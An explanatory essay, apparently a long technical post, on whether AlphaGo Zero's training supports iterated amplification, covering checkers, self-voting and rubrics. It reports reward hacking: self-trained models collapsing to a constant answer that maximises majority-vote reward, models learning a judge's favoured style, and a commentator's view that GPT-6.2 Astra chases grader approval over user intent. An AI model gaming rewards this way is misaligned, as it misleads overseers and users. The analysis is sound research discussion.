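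The results of random games are noisy but informative. If one side wins 60 of 100 random games from a position, it is probably ahead. A hundred random proposals for a city's transit system contain no such information, because there is no rule for picking out the better ones. Gurkenglas is right that H brings knowledge to the bottom of the tree, which gives iterated amplification a better start than random weights. But H knows the most about small questions, and that knowledge can't by itself show whether the transit plan at the top, assembled from thousands of answers, is any good.

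Without rollouts, AlphaGo Zero gets this grounding mostly from its self-play games, through training, and little of it during a search.

### Why a Go rating can't separate skill from aim

*A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) distinguishes a Go program's capability from its alignment. People who compare AlphaGo Zero with iterated amplification usually measure the program only by how often it wins. A Go program is aligned but incapable if it tries to win but loses to moderately skilled opponents. It can also be capable but misaligned. For example, a program that combines a strong tree search with a more or less arbitrary evaluation of positions will be very good at reaching the positions it rates highly, whether or not they lead to a win.

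AlphaGo Zero can drift in this direction. If its network overrates some bad positions, the search will steer play toward them, but further training corrects the mistaken values because they are inconsistent with what follows. Mennen therefore holds that the search stage raises both capability and alignment, while training the move probabilities lowers both by copying imperfectly. Since the program improved overall, the gains must have exceeded the losses. Iterated amplification should aim for the same balance, with the overseer restoring whatever alignment distillation loses.

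Mennen's standard is more realistic than requiring distillation to lose nothing. Suppose each distillation adds one unit of drift away from what the overseer wants, and each amplification removes half of the accumulated drift. Over many rounds, the drift after each distillation approaches two units. If the overseer doesn't notice any of the drift, it grows to 50 units after 50 rounds.

A Go program's rating reflects both its skill and its goal, because a program loses games if it plays badly or if it plays brilliantly for the wrong goal. The matches that established AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore also ruled out any serious drift from winning. This is good evidence for Christiano's claim about ability, that repeated improvement and distillation can take a system from nothing to superhuman skill. It doesn't test whether amplification and distillation preserve alignment by themselves, because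 the results of finished games kept correcting AlphaGo Zero's evaluations throughout training. For the assistant's work, H would have to make those corrections without knowing the result.

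## What a win condition contributes

A finished game of Go has a result that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. AlphaGo Zero's training used these results both to teach the network to evaluate positions and to test each new network before it replaced the old one. The results also exposed mistakes that every copy of the network shared.

### Labels, matches and resignations

Each finished game labels every position in it. If Black wins after 200 moves, the program has 200 new training positions, each marked +1 or −1 for the player whose turn it is. Anthony and colleagues tested how much these labels help in Hex. They first collected about 550,000 positions with a network that predicted only moves, then continued the run in two versions for equal time. In one version the network also learned to predict the winner, and this version became significantly stronger. The other version still benefited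 indirectly from Hex's win condition, because its search played random games to the end.

The 400-game match AlphaGo Zero played before each replacement of its network was easier to do without. Anthony and colleagues held no such matches, which would have taken too much computation compared with the rest of training, and they report that they didn't need them. AlphaZero also dropped the match. A match can also miss a serious fault, because it compares two networks that have learned from many of the same games. If both overrate the same kind of position, the fault gives neither an advantage, so the match doesn't reveal it.

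Labels from games can reveal that fault if the games are played to the end. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its search estimated were lost, so the recorded winner of a resigned game was only the program's prediction. Silver and colleagues therefore turned resignation off in 10 percent of the training games, about 2,500 of the 25,000 in each round. They used those games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5 percent.

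### A mistake that confirms itself

The two-state problem shows what can happen without finished games. At A, "safe" earns 0.4 and "go" leads to B, where "left" earns 0 and "right" earns 1. Suppose a model estimates left's value at 0.6 and right's at 0.4, and trains only on its own estimates.

At B the model chooses left, so it assigns B a value of 0.6. At A it chooses "go", since 0.6 is more than the 0.4 from "safe". It then goes to B, turns left and earns 0 instead of the estimated 0.6. The training target for B is the model's own estimate of 0.6, so the training error is zero and further rounds change nothing. Policy iteration guarantees that a fixed point is optimal only when the values are true, and here the values are false and the fixed point is the worst policy available.

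Every copy of the model gives 0.6, so it doesn't help to query more copies, take a vote among them, or run a search that stops at B and uses the model's evaluation.

One game played to the end does help. The result is 0, and if the model takes that as the value of left, it will choose right the next time it reaches B. But its estimate for right is still only 0.4, so "go" and "safe" now look equally good at A. If it happens to choose "go", the second game earns 1 and the model has found the best policy. If it always chooses "safe", that estimate stays at 0.4. A win condition corrects estimates only for the lines that the program plays, which is one reason AlphaGo Zero's training games need noise.

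### Why the errors need not add up

Even with real results, a network's evaluations are never exact, and every round of improvement builds on slightly wrong values. A classical theorem limits the damage for approximate policy iteration, which is policy iteration with estimated values in place of true ones. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the bound as

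limsup_{k→∞} max_s |V*(s) − V^{π_k}(s)| ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)²

Here V* is the value of an optimal policy and V^{π_k} is the true value of the learner's policy after k rounds. The left side is the largest long-run shortfall in any state. The largest error in the learner's value estimates, across all states and rounds, is ε. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8, or 180 times the error. If no single reward exceeds 1, the highest possible value is 10.

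The number of rounds does not appear on the right side. Each round keeps at most a fraction γ of the old shortfall and adds at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 0.18 in this example. Starting from a perfect policy, the shortfall can reach 0.18 after one round, 0.34 after two and 1.17 after ten. It never exceeds 1.8, because at 1.8 a 10 percent reduction equals the most that a round can add. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives a version for a finite number of rounds, t, in which the effect of a bad starting policy shrinks in proportion to γ^t.

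The argument requires ε to measure distance from the truth. In every round, the learner estimates what its current policy actually earns, so the previous round's error does not carry over. If it instead treated its previous estimates as the truth and added a new error of up to 0.01 each round, it could be wrong by 0.1 after ten rounds and by 1 after a hundred. The formula would still hold, but ε and the bound would grow with the number of rounds.

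A learner can safely reuse old estimates if it keeps adding real rewards to them. Approximate value iteration builds each estimate from the previous one, yet Scherrer and Lesner show that it has the same bound. Each update adds the true reward for the next step and multiplies the old estimate by γ, so old errors shrink.

The bound is also tight, meaning that some problems reach it. In Scherrer and Lesner's example, the states form a row, and there is a penalty for staying put but none for moving down the row. Errors no larger than ε, placed where they do the most harm, make each new policy stay put in one state, a different one every round, so the policy never settles. Cycling through all the policies found so far, instead of using only the latest, lowers the bound to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18 times the error when γ = 0.9. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014), which the AlphaGo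 Zero paper cites, finds that a scheme that makes smaller policy changes can also have an arbitrarily better guarantee, but the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially in 1/ε.

The theorem guarantees nothing about Go. AlphaGo Zero doesn't discount its results, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite. Nobody knows the network's largest error over all positions, either. The theorem explains how real results can keep errors from accumulating, but only matches could show that AlphaGo Zero played well.

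### Proofs in place of games

Formal mathematics has something close to a win condition, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in its language only if every step is valid. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han et al., 2022) used Lean to run expert iteration on theorems.

Polu and colleagues used a language model with 774 million parameters to generate proof steps. The search picks the most promising unproved goal, samples eight possible steps from the model, and runs them in Lean, which returns whatever remains to be proved. It can do this up to 512 times per attempt. The model also estimates how short the rest of the proof will be, and this estimate guides the search as a value function would. After each round, they trained the original model again on human proofs and all the proofs found so far, then used the new model to guide the next searches.

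"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" applied expert iteration to about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. Between the first and ninth iterations, the share the system had proved rose from 67.8 to 76.0 percent. On theorems kept out of training, its single-attempt success rate rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent.

A failed proof search carries less information than a lost game, because the statement may be false or may have a proof that the search didn't reach. Polu and colleagues had to treat the goals left unproved in a successful search as bad, although they knew some were provable. A statement that is far too hard also produces no proofs to learn from, whereas a game of Go produces a winner even when both players move at random.

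The model therefore needed problems just within its reach. Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and gave the model proofs of only 100 other, easy inequalities. Expert iteration eventually proved six inequalities at the hardest level, while the same search without retraining proved none, however many attempts it made in the experiment. The retrained model could use what it had learned from easier proofs.

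For competition mathematics, they also translated 327 problems into Lean by hand, 302 from textbooks and 25 from the MATH dataset. The share of problems solved in the test half of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, rose from 33.6 to 36.6 percent with 64 attempts per problem. The system could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a much larger Google DeepMind system built on the same principle. It combines a network of about 3 billion parameters with a tree search inspired by AlphaZero. To get enough training problems, the team had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations are wrong, but AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, so it can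 learn even from a false one. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that the search finds and Lean accepts. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on those before trying the original again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Lean guarantees that a proof fits the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem.

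### Answer keys and test suites

Many questions have no formal version but do have a known answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used such answers to improve GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The program keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the known one, trains the original model on the kept reasoning and answers, and repeats the process with the trained model.

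This loop stops improving once the model solves no new questions, because wrong answers provide nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues got further by giving the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asking it for reasoning that leads to that answer. They then trained on that reasoning as if the model had found it without the hint.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy reached 68.8 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with them. GPT-J had scored 36.6 percent with worked examples alone, and 60.0 percent after being trained to answer without reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the full method raised accuracy from 3.1 to 10.7 percent.

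The answer key is a weaker checker than Lean because it checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a guess is right 20 percent of the time. If the model solves 40 of 100 questions by sound reasoning and guesses on the other 60, it will get about 12 of the guesses right, and almost a quarter of the 52 examples kept will contain bad reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the trained models got worse.

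The filter also works only on questions with a known answer, whereas AlphaGo Zero can use its tree search on a position nobody has seen. STaR's trained model has to answer a new question without an answer key, so the filter helps only through what the model learned from the filtered examples.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports results from a similar recipe at much larger scale. Its model R1-Zero started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text. For each question, it wrote a group of answers with long reasoning. A program compared the final answers in mathematics with the key and ran code against tests. Training then made each answer more or less probable according to its advantage,

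A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward for answer i. The mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they earn the same reward and provide no direction for improvement, much as in STaR. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

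DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo and AlphaZero more closely and gave up. It split answers into steps, searched over them using MCTS guided by a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. One obstacle was that text has far more possible continuations than chess, and limiting how many the search could examine at each point tended to trap it in poor solutions. The other was that the value model, which has to judge unfinished reasoning at every step, proved hard to train well. Tree search with a value model trained beforehand could still improve answers, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the system.

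An answer key therefore replaces only part of what the rules of Go provide. It can score finished attempts, but a search also needs good evaluations of unfinished ones. AlphaGo Zero learned to make these evaluations from millions of complete games, in which the set of possible moves was limited. R1-Zero avoids the need for them by scoring whole answers.

Someone still has to write the questions and their answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a model set its own programming tasks. The model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to find the output. The model then tries to work out one of the three from the other two, such as the output from the program and the input, and Python checks the answer. Training rewards the model for solving tasks and for setting ones that it solves only some of the time. A 7-billion-parameter coding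 model trained this way improved its average score on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, although this training included no tasks written by people. Python provides the external objective, so the method is limited to tasks that a program can check.

### Long reasoning as amplification

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. One can see this as amplification, since the model calls itself repeatedly on a growing text. Training on the successful reasoning would then be distillation. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses AlphaGo Zero as the precedent and describes how a company could let a model reason at great length, train a new model to reach the same results with less reasoning, and repeat. Ord is unsure how far this would go for language models.

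*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, makes the same cycle one of the breakthroughs at an imagined AI company. In the scenario, such methods work at first mainly for mathematics and code, where the company can verify answers. They spread to other tasks once the models are good enough at judging work that has no clear right answer. The forecast assumes this second stage succeeds without providing evidence that it would.

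R1-Zero's training fits the reading only loosely. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to pick the search's moves in a single call, whereas R1-Zero learns to reason better, and its reasoning grew longer during training. That reasoning corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's search, so the training improved the search itself. Training a model to give the final answers without the reasoning would be closer to distillation.

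DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, and calls this distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained like R1-Zero scored 47.0 percent. But the smaller models, like R1, learned to write out long reasoning, and they learned it from a stronger model instead of an amplified version of themselves.

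The reading also leaves out the checker. Longer reasoning can go wrong in more places, and R1-Zero's training used an answer key and tests to determine which attempts to reinforce. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) observes that this approach works well in mathematics and coding but is hard to extend to more open-ended questions. Iterated amplification is meant for those questions, so the success of reasoning models supports it less than the shared pattern of thinking and training suggests.

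### New ability or better odds

AlphaGo Zero started from a random network and found moves and strategies that were not in that network in any useful sense. Researchers disagree about whether language models trained against a checker also gain new abilities or only become more reliable at what they could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@256 is over 99 percent because 256 attempts will almost surely include a success. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45 percent and pass@256 falls to 50 percent. The trained model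 is far more useful when it gets only one attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model that they trained on competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
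| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With many attempts per problem (large k), the base model overtook the trained one across several model families and in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the problems that the trained model solved.

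"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" attributes the contrast between AlphaGo Zero and reinforcement learning on language models to the number of possible actions and the starting point. Random play in Go still produces winners, but random text almost never contains a correct proof or a working program, so training has to start from a model that already writes sensible text. The model then learns almost entirely from attempts the base model was likely to write, and training makes the successful ones more common. Distillation from a stronger model, however, raised pass@k at every k, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the student would not have found.

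*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts lucky guesses. With hundreds of attempts, a base model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By this measure, trained models scored higher than base models at every k.

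Lucky guesses probably explain part of the gap in mathematics, but Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at 25 school problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. For the hardest AIME problems, the figure was five out of six, though both samples are small. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. *Thinking Sparks!* also favours the more modest view, citing evidence from Morris and colleagues (2026) that such training mostly activates abilities the base model already has.

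Longer training may let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of checkable tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that its base model failed no matter how many times it tried. Similarly, in Polu and colleagues' work on inequalities, only the retrained system proved any at the hardest level. Both projects gave the model varied problems that let it progress from easier to harder ones, whereas Yue and colleagues trained mostly on narrower sets and for fewer steps.

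These findings are compatible if what a model can learn depends on which problems it has a realistic chance of solving next. A checker can reward a new idea only after the model has produced it. Training on gradually harder problems can make rare successes common and give the model a realistic chance of solving the next problem. If the set of problems is fixed, training may just make the model better at repeating its existing successes.

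## Training without a win condition

Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions that have no checker, so its first experiment had to show that the loop can learn without one. In 2018, he and his colleagues ran that experiment on five puzzles whose true answers a computer can easily work out. They kept those answers out of the loop and used them only to grade the result and to train a second model for comparison.

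### Five puzzles and a hand-written overseer

Each puzzle consists of a set of facts and questions about them. The overseer H never sees all the facts together and has to access them by splitting the question into smaller ones.

| Puzzle | Facts | Question | How H splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated permutation | A rule σ that rearranges 64 items | Where is item x after k rearrangements? | Ask about half the rearrangements, then about the other half |
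| Assignments | A table for a function f and 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six bits | What is the sum over all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from s to t? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there, and add 1 |
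| Union find | 64 points in separate trees, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to x's tree? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label |

H was a short program, not a person. It could look up single facts, such as where one rearrangement sends an item, and always got the correct answer. All other subquestions went to the model A, which began by answering at random.

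A human H could not answer millions of questions, so Christiano and colleagues also trained a model, H′, to stand in for H. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. H answered a sample of questions with A's help, and the system recorded every subquestion and answer.
2. H′ learned from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with A's help.
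4. A learned, by ordinary supervised learning, to give the final answers from step 3 in one call.

H′ had to keep learning throughout training because A's answers changed as A improved. A trained only on questions and final answers, so it could solve a puzzle in a completely different way from H.

### One permutation, two rounds

Suppose σ sends item 3 to place 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 5, and we want to find where item 3 ends up after four rearrangements, written σ⁴(3).

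In the first round, H splits σ⁴(3) into two questions about σ², and A answers both at random, so the result is useless. But H can answer σ²(3) without A by looking up σ(3) = 7 and σ(7) = 2. After many questions like this one, A can answer any question about σ² in a single call.

In the second round, H asks A for σ²(3) and gets 2, then asks for σ²(2) and gets 5. The training target for σ⁴(3) is therefore 5, which is correct, although no one gave the system any answers about σ⁴.

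Each further round doubles the size of the exponents A can handle. Looking up facts is enough for exponents 2 and 3, the next level covers 4 to 7, and the fifth covers 32 to 63, the largest in the experiment. In the actual training, all four processes ran continuously rather than in separate rounds. Training began with 8 items and moved towards 64, and the puzzles became harder whenever A matched at least 85 percent of its training targets.

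Mistakes can build up along this chain, because an answer at one level needs two correct answers from the level below. If A added new mistakes on 1 percent of questions at each level, and training on the lower levels then stopped, accuracy would fall from 99 percent at the first level to 97, 93, 86 and 73 percent at the next four. In the experiment, the losses were much smaller. H′ with A's help was only slightly less accurate at each level than A alone at the level below, probably because training on the easier questions never stopped.

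### The results and where the truth came in

Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles and was at most modestly slower than supervised learning on the true answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of those answers, while iterated amplification needed H to work through only 6,000 questions for the assignments puzzle, 24,000 for shortest paths, and numbers in between for the other three. It needed so few because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it.

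The loop used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one target took three to ten calls to both A and H′, and training then used each target about ten times. Christiano and colleagues also had H′ consult a running average of recent versions of A, which seemed to make training more stable.

The experiment shows that a model can go from random answers to competence when its only training targets come from a process built on the model itself. No one scored its final answers, but H worked only from true statements. The rule that σ^2k(x) equals σ^k applied twice to x is a mathematical fact, and so is everything H looks up. H's conclusion is therefore correct whenever A answers the subquestions correctly.

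Suppose H had a bug and treated an odd exponent like the even number just below it. If asked about 63 rearrangements, H would ask about 31 twice. Each question about 31 would lead to two about 15, and so on down to 1, and the final answer would be the one for 32 rearrangements. A could learn this wrong answer as easily as the right one, with equally low training error. Christiano and colleagues would have found the bug only because they had the true answers for grading.

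"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" acknowledges that its experiments do not show whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts. Its case for real tasks rests on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals, and on the point that amplification has to help only a little for the model being trained, A, to have something to learn. For a transit system, the paper suggests that the human expert, H, compare two designs by usefulness, cost and risk. If that list leaves out something important, H cannot look up a fact that would reveal the omission.

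### Letting a model vote on its own answers

Some researchers who train language models have removed the overseer as well. In the simplest method, the model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This vote serves as amplification, since it is usually right more often than a single answer, and training serves as distillation. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim as getting a single response to perform as well as the vote.

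In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 32 answers to each problem. They trained it on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems from none of them. At its peak, the trained model scored about twice as high as the original. For two of the collections, that peak matched the peak of a model trained with the true answers.

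The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with the true answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps at 75 percent of the level eventually reached with the true answers, and then collapsed. Training for more than two passes through one of the other collections also ended in collapse. The reward jumped to its maximum just as accuracy fell, so it gave no warning. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem.

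When the reward is for matching the majority answer, a model that answers "1" all 32 times on every problem earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues note that a constant answer is therefore an optimal policy, so extended training may well find it, especially if it is easier to learn than mathematics. They recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to choose when. This works, but the known answers bring back an external objective.

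Rewarding confidence is even riskier. A self-certainty reward rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words, whatever those words are. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares this reward with majority voting over long training runs.

| Model and subject | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Reward spikes, then performance falls | Complete collapse |
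| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | Performance falls while the reward rises | Performance falls while the reward rises |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Stable | Collapse after about 200 steps |

The only stable run used a model that its developers had already specialised in mathematics.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a partial remedy for training collapse. Three self-rewarding methods collapsed on both of its training sets, but training stayed stable when the model's answers to each question were graded against its answers to a rephrased version, and vice versa. Adding the rephrased questions to the training data without this cross-check did not prevent collapse. A model that answers "1" to everything would still pass the cross-check, so the method makes this kind of collapse less likely but still possible.

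### Why wrong votes can still teach

The early gains also need explaining, because rewarding the majority answer to a single question can only make the model's favourite answer more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of that answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one wrong answer 50 percent of the time, enough training on that question will make it almost always wrong.

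Training can take a model beyond the accuracy of its original vote, contrary to this account. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an experiment in which training raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 66.4 to 85.2 percent on a standard set of mathematics problems. Afterwards, even the model's single answers were more accurate than the original vote.

Their explanation is that a model trains on many problems at once, and all of them change the same weights. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems account for the rest. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those problems.

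A wrong vote does lasting harm only if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong votes. If 100 wrong votes push in unrelated directions, their sum is only about ten times as long as a single push, because such sums grow with the square root of the number of pushes, whereas it would be a hundred times as long if they all pushed the same way. The correct votes share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated errors.

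Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting true labels. When they flipped 30 percent of the labels at random, the expected training step shrank to 40 percent of its size but kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the step lost its direction. In five models from two families, the errors of majority votes were as unrelated to one another as random noise. A learned reward model, a network trained to score answers, did measurably worse because it favoured the same kind of response on every problem.

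The result holds for one training step at a time, but over a whole run, the model trained on true answers still finished ahead. A habit that earns reward on every problem, such as always answering "1", is also a shared direction, so the shared weights that spread correct reasoning could spread the habit too. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) mentions a study by Ding that traces one form of collapse to this sharing.

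In iterated amplification, the number of mistakes the overseer H makes matters less than whether they have a common cause. If H is tired and misreads one answer in ten, the errors are noise that training mostly averages out. But if H always trusts the longer explanation, the model learns to write long explanations.

### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can only learn from its own judgments if it judges answers better than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) turns this into a quantity called the generation-verification gap. A verifier g scores the answers of a generator f, and a filter keeps or favours the ones that score well. The gap is

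gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where J is the average quality of the answers, for example the share that are correct. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and it accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82 percent are correct, compared with 60 percent of all answers, so the gap is 22 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. If it accepted only 30 of the correct answers and 36 of the wrong ones, because its mistakes tended to pass its own check, only 45 percent of the accepted answers would be correct. The gap would then be −15 points, and training on those answers would make the model worse.

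The gap also closes as the model trains. Suppose the model trains on the 66 accepted answers until it produces the same mixture, 82 percent correct. If its judgments haven't changed, it now accepts everything it writes, including the remaining mistakes, so the gap is zero after one round. Further progress requires the model to evaluate answers more accurately. Go doesn't have this limit, because the rules never count a lost game as a win, however strong the program becomes. The Go program in Yudkowsky's thought experiment does have it, because it trains only on its own evaluations.

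A model's ability to improve without the true answers seems to depend on its size. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but could not progress to six or eight people without the true answers. A model with 1 billion parameters often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them. Models with 12 billion or more parameters came closer to the performance of models trained with the true answers. Other studies have found self-improvement in models with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the type of model.

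*rTaste* (2026) provides some evidence about the gap in open-ended work as well. It gave AI agents a recent paper on language processing and had them propose five cheap follow-up experiments, then choose the best. It found no evidence that an agent's choice was better than the agent's first proposal. If a filter does no better than taking the first answer, the gap is too small to measure, and training on the filter's choices would teach the model little.

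### Rubrics, judges and raters

When a task has no checker, a developer can use human ratings, a language model judge, or a rubric (a written list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time).

A rubric splits a grading question into smaller ones, much as H splits a question to be answered. For "Is this a good transit plan?", one of the smaller questions might be whether the plan estimates maintenance costs. The choice of questions determines what counts as good, so a plan with an invented maintenance figure would satisfy a rubric that asks only for an estimate. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* describes a method called SERPO that extends self-training to tasks without a single right answer by replacing the majority vote with rubrics developed from the model's own answers. The criteria then come from the same model they are supposed to correct.

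A judge model may favour one style of answer on every task, whether or not the answer is good. Its errors then share a direction, in Wilson and colleagues' terms, and the model being trained learns that style.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. That would fit a model trained heavily on AI judges' ratings, but it is a user's impression and not evidence of how OpenAI trained the model.

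A model's work can look worse to human graders than its benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmarks.

Human ratings can be noisy. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, agreement was 68 percent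 among judgments they called strongly confident.

If two raters each independently pick the better proposal with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53 percent therefore implies that each is right about 62 percent of the time, and 68 percent agreement implies 80 percent. Ratings this accurate are noisy but usable, since unrelated errors average out. But raters who share a misconception also agree, so high agreement cannot show that they are right, just as a majority vote cannot show that a model is right.

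Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the company's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a Latent Space interview, presents the agent as an "existence proof" for domains where no one can verify the answers. No program can determine which of two reports is better, yet people find the agent's reports useful.

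The example refutes the view that reasoning models can succeed only where a checker exists, but it is weaker evidence for iterated amplification. Readers can tell a good report from a poor one fairly well and can check its claims against its references, so reports are considerably easier to verify than to write. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks where a person's unaided judgment is not good enough. We also can't tell from a product's usefulness which training signal produced it, because skills learned on checkable questions may carry over to reports.

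### Research with and without a score

Two studies from August 2026 show how much a score matters within a single field, AI safety research, which laboratories may want to hand over to AI systems. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, co-wrote both studies.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten faults in small open models to fix, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could build on one another's results.

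The score combined three to five benchmarks for each fault. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.57, so a method could not do well by ignoring one benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

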